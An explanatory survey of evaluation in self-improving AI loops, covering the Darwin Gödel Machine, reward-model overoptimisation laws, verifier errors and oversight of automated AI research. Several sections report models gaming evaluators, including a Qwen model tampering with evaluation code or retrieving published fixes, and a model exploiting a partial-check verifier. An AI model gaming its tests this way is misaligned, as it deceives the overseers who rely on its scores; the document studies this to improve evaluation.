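# Whether evaluation can keep pace with optimisation in AI systems that improve their own training

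## How a self-improving loop uses an evaluator

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better version of itself, which then helps to build the next. I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and Jürgen Schmidhuber later described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. No one knows how to supply such proofs for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which may help a coding system built for one setup but hinder one built for another. Working systems therefore rely on measurement instead of proof. They try a change, score the result and use the score to decide whether to keep the change.

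The evaluator is whatever does the scoring. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, defines a system as self-improving when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, with an evaluator determining what "better" means. Much then depends on whether the scores stay accurate as the systems that search for high scores become more capable.

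### One turn of the loop

In each turn of the loop, the system produces one or more candidates, such as answers to a problem, new versions of its own code or different training recipes. The evaluator scores each candidate, and a rule turns the scores into decisions, for instance by keeping the best candidate and discarding the rest. The changed system then produces the next candidates. The optimiser is the part of the loop that produces candidates and pushes their scores up. It may be a model in training, a search procedure, or an agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor) that edits its own program.

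Suppose a programmer wants a function that counts the days between two dates, and will accept any function that passes ten tests. The number of tests passed is the proxy score, which the evaluator reports. The true score is how often the function is right across all pairs of dates, which is what the programmer cares about. A function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year may pass all ten tests and still be right nearly always. A function that is just a table of the ten expected answers also passes, but it is useless. The table is a case of reward hacking because it raises the proxy score without the intended improvement in the true score. Reward hacking does not require an intention to cheat. If a generator varies programs blindly and a rule keeps whichever passes the most tests, the rule will keep the table as readily as a correct function.

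The chance of such a table turning up depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the process selects for a high score. Possible measures are the number of candidates tried, the number of training steps, or how far a trained model has diverged from its starting point. A search through a million programs applies far more pressure than a programmer who asks for one function and tests it.

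### Weights, code and whole laboratories

The most familiar version of the loop changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model writes several answers to each problem, the evaluator scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This selection is gradual, spread over many small adjustments that nobody inspects individually. In a simple variant called STaR, the model writes out its reasoning and is then trained on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Chen and colleagues point out that filters of this kind also keep lucky guesses with wrong reasoning, and the next generation is trained on those too.

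The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its agents' code and keeps the weights of the underlying language model fixed. The code it can edit includes the prompts, tools and working routine around the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent that had two tools, a command line and a file editor. At each turn, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its score, falls with the number of working offspring it already has, and never reaches zero. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing Python projects, or from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

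Testing is expensive, so it is done in stages. On SWE-bench, a new agent first gets 10 tasks, which mainly check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. It is tested on a total of 200 only if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two. The archive keeps every agent that compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. The score therefore mainly affects how many later agents descend from an agent, rather than whether it stays in the archive. Keeping lower-scoring agents was useful, since the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score. The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

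After 80 turns, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the first agent. A comparison run in which the original agent made all the modifications improved early and then levelled off, which suggests that the better agents were also better at making changes. On Polyglot, scores on the 50 tasks that guided the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the whole of Polyglot, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%, a gain about two thirds as large. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not obviously easier. The best agent, which the search had picked for its results on those 50, scored about seven points lower on the full benchmark. Selection on a small sample tends to produce such a gap, though with 50 tasks chance alone could account for much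 of it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents' gains carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved there. Less carried over in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the starting agent 19.0%. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence of general skill rather than exploitation of one benchmark's quirks, and for the SWE-bench run that seems right. They assume throughout that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself. They also warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

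Later systems keep fewer of their components fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole lineage. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be edited.

When a laboratory's models do part of the research on their successors, the loop is slower and less clearly defined. Each generation is a new model, and the candidates are changes to training data, algorithms or computing infrastructure. Some of these changes are easy to score. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves programs against an automatic evaluator, found faster routines for multiplying matrices and better schedules for data centres, and Google used them in its own AI infrastructure. Chen and colleagues call this the clearest existing example of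 AI output that compounds into AI development. Other decisions, especially which research question to pursue, have no automatic evaluator, so people still do most of the evaluating.

### Kinds of evaluator

A proof checker checks that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Chen and colleagues place it at the top of their verification hierarchy because a search can run against it indefinitely without getting a false proof accepted. It cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant, and most work has no formal statement.

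Executable tests run a candidate and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. They take little compute, and a candidate cannot pass them by being persuasive. They catch the faults their author anticipated but do not check behaviour outside the tested cases, as with the table of dates.

For qualities that nobody can write a test for, such as whether an explanation is helpful, developers often train a reward model. This is a neural network that learns from human judgements, typically choices between two answers, to score any answer. It may also learn to reward features that merely accompanied the preferred answers, such as length. An AI judge is a language model with written instructions for grading, and it can follow an argument and give reasons for its verdict. Chen and colleagues cite agreement with human raters of around 80%, but also biases towards answers in a certain position,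 longer answers and the judge's own answers. The last bias is a particular problem in a self-improving loop, where the judge and the candidate may be the same model and so share the same errors. Judges also struggle with research plans. SoundnessBench, a test the survey describes, used 1,099 research proposals taken from submissions to a machine-learning conference, along with reviewers' soundness scores, and found that twelve leading models tended to overrate the proposals' soundness.

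Human reviewers, unlike most other evaluators, can notice that the test measures the wrong thing. However, human review is slow and expensive, and reviewers overlook faults in long or unfamiliar work.

In the simplest arrangement, the system evaluates itself, using only its own confidence or self-criticism. In an experiment called the Mirror Loop, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round made it rise again.

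From these cases, Chen and colleagues draw their central claim that every self-improving loop uses some signal as a substitute for human judgement, and that "the loop's ceiling is exactly the quality of that substitute". "Exactly" is stronger than their evidence supports. They describe the match between evaluator quality and demonstrated improvement as a qualitative pattern across the literature, not a measured law. They also report at least one case that is hard to fit to the claim, in which a model got better at writing code by training on its own samples without any verifier (an evaluator that checks whether a single answer is correct). Nobody yet knows how far such gains can go. Even with an accurate evaluator, a loop can also keep improving at a task that is no longer worth doing.

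### Accuracy, robustness and throughput

An evaluator's capacity has at least three parts. Accuracy on ordinary candidates is how often its verdicts are correct on work that was not selected by score. Robustness under selection is how often its verdicts are correct on candidates selected for their high scores. Throughput is how many verdicts it can deliver in a given time at an acceptable cost.

An evaluator can be accurate without being robust. For example, a test suite might accept every correct function and reject 99% of wrong ones. If half of the functions submitted are correct, about 99% of those it accepts are correct. But on a very hard task, only one function in 10,000 might be correct. If a search tries 10,000 functions, the same suite accepts the correct one and about 100 wrong ones, so about 99% of what it accepts is wrong. This assumes that the search draws wrong functions at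 random. An optimiser that learns from its scores will produce more of the kinds of wrong function that pass, so the rejection rate will fall too.

The three parts need not improve together. More processors let a test suite run faster, but it still misses the same kinds of failure. A stronger language model may judge ordinary answers more accurately yet be just as easy to fool with answers shaped by an optimiser. Designers also trade one part against another, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested weak agents on 10 tasks and promising ones on 200.

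Human review is usually limited by throughput. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more of the code. People also do only a small part of the company's monitoring of its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour rather than testing whether a change makes a better model, but both kinds of judgement need the same scarce expert time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks,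 may not show whether oversight is keeping pace with automated research, and proposes measures that would.

### How far such loops exist in 2026

Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed keeps people somewhere in the loop. Typically an automatic signal scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. Loops that generate, validate and apply their own changes without human review are rare in the literature, and Chen and colleagues see the highest stakes in those that also rewrite their own definition of "better". They can observe leading companies' practices only through what those companies publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise found that public information on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

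The most specific release so far, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own models perform. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above. No measured area had reached level 5.

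Anthropic produced these figures itself, from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The index also counts only who does the work, and does not measure how much better the resulting models are or how reliably anyone can tell.

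An outside check by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, followed in November. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself, though they disagreed on some points. ETV Bharat's article of the same title (2026) reproduces a statement in reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by exactly how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

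Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR also cautioned that the acceleration might be confined to tasks that software or a language model can grade. If so, research is speeding up mainly where an automated evaluator already exists, as one would expect from Chen and colleagues' argument. But the estimate is based on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show how fast less well-specified work is moving.

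## Why a fixed evaluator becomes less reliable as the optimiser improves

Suppose developers test an evaluator once, find it accurate, and keep using it while the models it scores get better. The argument that the evaluator will become less reliable is as follows.

1. Every evaluator accepts some wrong candidates.
2. Selection favours whatever the evaluator accepts, right or wrong.
3. A stronger optimiser reaches more of the wrong candidates that the evaluator accepts.
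4. So the accuracy that developers measured on one generation does not carry over to the next.

A fixed evaluator, such as a test suite, becomes less reliable because the next generation of the system writes different programs, and more of them are ones the suite wrongly passes. This can happen even though the suite always returns the same result for the same program.

The argument concerns wrong acceptances rather than wrong rejections. When an evaluator rejects a correct answer, the optimiser loses a useful example, but when it accepts a wrong answer, the optimiser learns to produce more like it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares the two errors on access-control rules, which decide whether a piece of software may perform an action. A program can compute the right verdict for every case, so the true score is known exactly. Training on a faulty verifier lowered the true reward.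 Across four verifiers, this loss rose 2.3 times as steeply with the size of the error when the verifier accepted too much as when it accepted too little. Four verifiers are a small sample, but the direction of the result is expected.

### Two worked examples

If an evaluator accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, and a problem is so hard that every candidate is wrong, the chance that at least one of 10 candidates passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. With 1,000 candidates it is about 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. This increase comes only from trying more candidates, since the optimiser's ability and the evaluator's error rate per candidate stay the same.

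Suppose the optimiser improves while the evaluator continues to accept every correct answer. In one generation, 10% of attempts are correct and 0.1% are successful exploits, meaning wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the evaluator accepts 101, of which 100 (99%) are correct. In the next generation, 15% of attempts are correct and 5% are successful exploits. The evaluator now accepts 200 out of 1,000 attempts, of which 150 (75%) are correct.

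The second generation gives 50% more correct answers than the first, but its proxy score has nearly doubled. Anyone relying on the old figure of 99% would expect 198 of the 200 accepted answers to be right. The evaluator's true-negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects) has dropped from 99.9% to about 94%, although the evaluator has not changed. If a third generation is then trained on the accepted answers, a quarter of that data will be wrong.

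These numbers are invented, and the result depends on exploits growing faster than correct answers. If correct answers had risen to 50% and exploits to 0.5%, 99% of accepted answers would still have been correct. The three premises do not determine which grows faster.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when exploiting the verifier reduces the share of a model's answers that are correct. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model trains on the verdicts of an automatic verifier. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct answer. If it accepts a share *p* of all answers, and a share *q* of the accepted answers are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). Training raises *p*, but the share of correct answers falls if *p* times the rate at which *q* rises exceeds (1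 − *q*) times the rate at which *p* rises. This happens when the shift towards exploits removes more correct answers than the rise in acceptance adds. In the example above, *p* has reached 20% and *q* 25%, so 15% of answers are correct. If *p* then rose to 22%, the share of correct answers would drop below 15% once *q* passed about 32%.

Two effects change *q*. First, exploits contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Second, whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make exploits more or less likely than correct answers, depending on the task. If it favours correct answers over exploits strongly enough, *q* falls. Moya and colleagues simulated three starting points. When half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness declined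 throughout. When 30% were wrong, it rose for a while and then declined. When 10% were wrong, correctness and reward both improved for the whole run, so a fixed, faulty verifier can be good enough, at least for a time.

In one constructed case, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The model had started from examples that included as many exploits as correct answers, so the result shows that a near-total collapse is possible but is weak evidence of how common it is.

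More importantly for a self-improving loop, the same work shows that the complete record of such a training run (prompts, answers, verdicts and everything computed from them) would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. In the second worked example, developers would see acceptance rise from 10.1% to 20% but could not tell from anything in the log that a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong.

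### The Qwen team's thesis

The best-known recent statement of the argument is *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), by the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. The paper argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow" ("policy" means the model in training). It gives two reasons. First, people cannot fully specify what they want from a piece of software, and often discover an omission only when a program exposes it, so every test or scoring guide is a proxy for what they intend. Second, training widens the gap between the proxy and the intention, because the model learns to satisfy the proxy in whatever way works.

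Some of the team's data show how training can select for shortcuts that pass the tests. The team reviewed a Qwen model's attempts at repairing real software projects for shortcuts. In about 4% of attempts the model retrieved an existing solution, and those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, against 60% for all attempts. Attempts in which it tampered with the evaluation code passed 41% of the time, after the team had closed off some obvious leaks. Reinforcement learning on test results would tend to make retrieval more common, but not tampering. These are correlations, and the model may have tampered more often on harder tasks. But in a training run without monitoring, the team saw the pass rate stay high while passes obtained without shortcuts fell.

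Experience with coding agents cannot establish a claim as universal as "no fixed reward function". The rules of Go are a fixed evaluator, and programs trained by playing under them became stronger than any human without anyone revising the rules. The claim is more plausible for work whose goal nobody has fully written down, which includes most software.

The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem (1953) as independent support for the view that no perfect verifier exists. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as sorting every list correctly. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

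The theorem rules out an automatic checker that always finishes and is right about every program, but it does not show that a checker must accept wrong programs. A checker can be designed to accept only programs that come with a valid proof. It will reject many correct programs, as the theorem requires, but it will never accept a wrong one. The theorem also does not apply to properties that a computer can settle by running the program for a limited time, such as whether it gives the right output on a thousand listed inputs within ten seconds. Finally, the theorem holds equally for programs written by a beginner and by the strongest model, so it cannot explain why an evaluator would do worse from one generation to the next.

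### Gleave's argument about exploitable helpers

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, observes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for making an advanced AI system safe rely on other AI systems, such as reward models and AI judges, to train or check it. Gleave knew of no machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. If these helper systems are equally vulnerable, training the main system to get high scores from them is in effect an attack on them, and the attacker may be just the routine that adjusts the main system's weights.

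Making the helpers more capable may not remove their weaknesses. Gleave's main evidence for this is KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. He and his colleagues trained an adversary against it with less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, and the adversary beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. A later strategy won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. The adversary was not a better Go player in general. It had practised against one fixed opponent until it found something that worked, as an optimiser does with a fixed evaluator. Go is an unusually demanding test because resisting an opponent is the whole aim of the game. But it is only one game, and training does not always give an optimiser the adversary's advantage of practising against a frozen copy.

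Gleave rates the risk of a helper being fooled as high when its score is the training signal. The risk is lower when the helper only inspects the finished system, because training then does not directly reward the model for fooling it. But a laboratory that has spent a great deal on a model will probably respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and trying again, and each retry selects slightly for models that pass.

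According to Gleave, whether the helpers fall further behind depends on how quickly robustness improves with scale compared with capability. The gap widens if robustness improves more slowly and closes if it improves faster. At the time, no one had measured those rates. He gave subjective probabilities of 20% that the problem would be solved before "transformative" AI, 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it would never be solved. He saw some reason for hope because an overseer that learns during training can correct itself once people notice an exploit, and because capability often brings some robustness with it.

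### Whether checking is easier than producing

*The Verification Horizon* argues that coding agents now produce complex programs easily, and that checking those programs reliably has become the harder task. This would reverse an old intuition in computing, that a solution is easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may take years, for example, but a computer can confirm them instantly by multiplying them together. If this intuition holds generally, an evaluator can keep up with an optimiser on far fewer resources, and a model that gets better at producing answers should have little trouble judging them.

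Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Factoring has a complete definition of a correct answer, but whoever checks a bug fix has to work out what the users wanted and then look for misbehaviour that no test covers. The Qwen team faced this problem when it built an AI judge that could explore each project and run commands to screen the team's training tasks. The judge's F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 100%) was between 91% and 95%, depending on the set-up, when it assessed whether a task's instructions were clear. The score fell to between 75% and 81% when it assessed whether the tests matched the instructions.

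Even where checking is easier, it may not be reliable enough. In the first worked example, the evaluator has a 63% chance of passing at least one wrong answer in 1,000 tries, however little effort each check takes. When checks take little effort, developers can reduce this risk by running more of them. If two checks each pass 0.1% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only one wrong answer in a million passes both, and the chance of a failure in 1,000 tries drops to 0.1%. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because two test suites by the same author, or two judges built on the same language model, are likely to miss the same errors, and optimisation will favour answers that contain those errors.

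There is little direct evidence on whether judging or writing is harder for current models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, with other language models as judges. A judge with 14 billion parameters trained a 4-billion-parameter writer better than smaller judges did, at least when the judges gave verdicts without writing out their reasoning. The researchers decline to conclude from this that judging takes more capacity than writing, since parameter counts alone cannot show which is harder.

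### How the true score falls under optimisation

The size of the effect has to be measured, because the arguments so far predict only its direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements at OpenAI with GPT-3 models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They called the effect overoptimisation, which occurs when a system improves its proxy score so far that the true score suffers.

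Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every point, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and measured how the true score changed.

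The experiments optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. Each answer from the optimised model has one probability under that model and another under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, taken over the optimised model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and 1 if every answer the model now gives is about 2.7 times as probable as it used to be. For best-of-n, the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms, gives the divergence without any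 measurement. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they used its square root, *d*, as the distance the optimised model had moved from the starting one.

In best-of-n sampling, the gain in true score followed *d*(α − β*d*). In reinforcement learning it followed *d*(α − β log *d*). The coefficient α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. Both have to be fitted to data, separately for each method. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling. The gain then peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2, which corresponds to about 147 samples:

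| Samples (*n*) | KL divergence | Distance (*d*) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. The gain then declines slowly as the number of samples grows, returning to zero after about 24 million. The reinforcement-learning curve also rises and then falls, peaking where log *d* equals α/β − 1.

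Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. This is stronger support for the formula than a fit made after seeing all the results. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising.

If the proxy score is the true score plus random noise, and the true score and the noise are both normally distributed, optimising the proxy makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't make it fall. Selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for lucky noise, but if the true score and the noise vary equally, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because the answers drift away from those on which the proxy was trained. For instance, a reward model that has learned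 to give longer answers higher scores will keep doing so when the answers are already far too long. In their reading, noise lowers α, and drift accounts for most of β.

Larger reward models had a steadily smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α barely depended on reward model size. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A moderate improvement in robustness can support much more search. If β in the example above were 0.125 instead of 0.25, the peak would move from *d* = 2 to *d* = 4, the best attainable gain would double, and the useful number of samples would rise from 147 to about 24 million.

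In a more recent experiment, a better evaluator also helped but did not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two AI judges that score answers against a list of criteria. One agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76–82% of the time, and the other 92%. Training against the second judge led to less reward hacking, but throughout the run that judge still gave credit on some criteria where the panel did not.

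### Whether larger models over-optimise more

Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model started from a better position and gained less from the optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy score and true score was almost the same. This result does not support the premise that a stronger optimiser reaches more of the evaluator's errors, and Gao and colleagues described it as contrary to intuition.

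They also cautioned that they had tested only two sizes, and that the laws might break down if later models could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They thought none of their own models could. By 2026 this second caveat is serious, because an agent can look up the published fix for a bug, as the Qwen model sometimes did, which no GPT-3 model answering a prompt could have done.

Later results point in different directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score, which showed the same rise and fall. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted this pattern, though a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters,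 over-optimised almost immediately, while the one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. But in these methods the model being trained also acts as the reward model, so a larger model is both a stronger optimiser and a stronger evaluator, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Raychev and colleagues kept the judge separate, and their results depended on the kind of judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, the largest writer (8 billion parameters) reached its best true score at about step 130 of training and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at around step 460. The premise predicts this pattern. But the largest writer's peak was also the highest, and with a judge that gave only its verdict, larger writers did better. The researchers say that larger models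 may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data do not identify the cause. They counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured divergence, so both findings can be right if larger models move further with each step.

Their study also shows that an evaluator's measured accuracy may be a poor guide to how good a writer it trains. A version of the reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy on a fixed set of story pairs trained a better writer than a version from later in the judge's own training with 82.3%. All of these results treat a learned reference judge's score as the true score, and that judge may have blind spots too. In one of the most successful runs, 94% of the stories the writer produced at its peak opened with the same line.

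Coding agents supply the clearest evidence on the other side. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then runs hidden tests on what they build. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores therefore shrank as capability, roughly measured by scores on the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, rose, though it did not reach zero for any model. This is probably because stronger models more often write programs that work, so they rely less on programs that only pass the visible tests. In the terms of the second worked example, correct answers grew faster than exploits. This might not continue if the models trained for a long time on the visible tests.

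On balance, greater capability does not by itself make over-optimisation worse. A more capable model has more ways to get the right answer and more ways to pass the evaluation with a wrong one, and the outcome depends on which the training rewards more. The evidence that optimising against a fixed evaluator eventually does harm is much stronger than the evidence that larger models reach that point sooner.

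### How many labels extra optimisation requires

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much more data it takes to train a reward model that permits more optimisation. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The attainable gain in true score grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller. Here *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *K* is the divergence budget, the maximum KL divergence allowed between the optimised model and the starting one.

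The formula comes from a simplified setting in which the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A model that may diverge only by *K* can shift its choices only so far towards good answers, which limits its gain to σ√(2*K*). The labels impose a second limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and nothing in the data distinguishes the rest. The model can therefore do no better than pick the best of the compared answers, and the expected maximum of *N* normal draws grows only as σ√(2 log *N*). The lower of the two limits determines the achievable gain. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can beat these limits, and that a suitable choice of comparisons can come within a constant factor of them.

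The practical advice is to let the divergence *K* grow in proportion to log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, 1,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 7 and a million support about 14. Each further unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million also raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

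The label requirement is less severe for best-of-n sampling, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. A developer who wants to search through ten times as many answers needs, very roughly, ten times as many labels (or up to a hundred times, if the less favourable of the two bounds is the accurate one). Reinforcement learning may differ. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps. But reinforcement learning also achieves less optimisation per unit of divergence, so one cannot apply the same label requirement directly.

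Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true scores and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true score that each proxy could deliver. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, √*M* for 80%, and *M* for 57%. Log *M* accounted for 99.0%, so the results at this size barely distinguish it from the proposed formula. For the larger proxies, √(log *M*) fitted significantly better than log *M* when the labels had no errors. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, √(log *M*) still accounted for about 95–96% of the variation. Within this set-up, the evidence therefore seems strong that extra labels bring steeply diminishing returns, but somewhat weaker for the exact formula.

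The set-up is limited because the labels came from a model instead of people, and the optimisation selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model without training a new one. The formula describes the best gain that the data can support, which levels off as *K* increases. Unlike the 2022 curves, it does not predict how far the true score will fall if developers keep optimising.

### Cases in which the argument does not hold

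A fixed evaluator becomes less reliable in this way only if it sometimes accepts wrong candidates, which a sound checker never does. Proof checkers come close to being sound, as long as the formal statement expresses what was intended, so they can be used to approve or reject changes to a self-improving system.

In other cases the evaluator does make mistakes, but no optimiser can find them. The argument then fails because stronger optimisation doesn't lead to more exploits. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, requires that any verifier used as a training reward have no region of inputs where the score is wrong "in a way that a search can reach". In cryptography, for example, a system that admits anyone with the right key would also admit someone who guessed it, but if the key is long enough, no feasible search will find it. But whether an error is out of reach depends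 on the searcher. Gleave recalls that the Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, is still secure in practice as far as anyone knows. For learned evaluators such as reward models, nobody can calculate in advance how much search it would take to find an error.

The third case is an evaluator that improves along with the optimiser. All three premises may be true of each version, but the conclusion does not follow, because the next generation faces a different version. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate that training a new reward model *k* times, at equal distances along the way, raises the final true score by β*d* log *k*. Going from one reward model to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. This assumes α and β stay the same each time,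 which is doubtful if each generation finds subtler exploits than the last. Retraining also does not reduce the losses from noise.

Fresh labels can still greatly improve training when they cover the relevant answers. In the digit task where correctness had fallen to 2.2%, Moya and colleagues corrected the training using true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers. Correctness rose to 95.2%, even though the same faulty verifier stayed in place. Aouad and colleagues' theorem may also overstate how many labels are needed here, because it covers only comparisons chosen in advance, whereas a loop can collect labels on the answers its latest generation gives.

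## How the gap between capability and evaluator robustness is measured

Developers usually validate an evaluator by measuring how often its verdicts agree with trusted ones on a set of candidates. This agreement rate overstates the evaluator's reliability once a system trains against that evaluator, because those candidates were not selected to score well. According to *No Free Checker*, a September 2026 survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, the problem is smaller when developers use a verifier only to choose demonstrations or rank finished policies (the programs that control robots), because a few errors then average out over many candidates.

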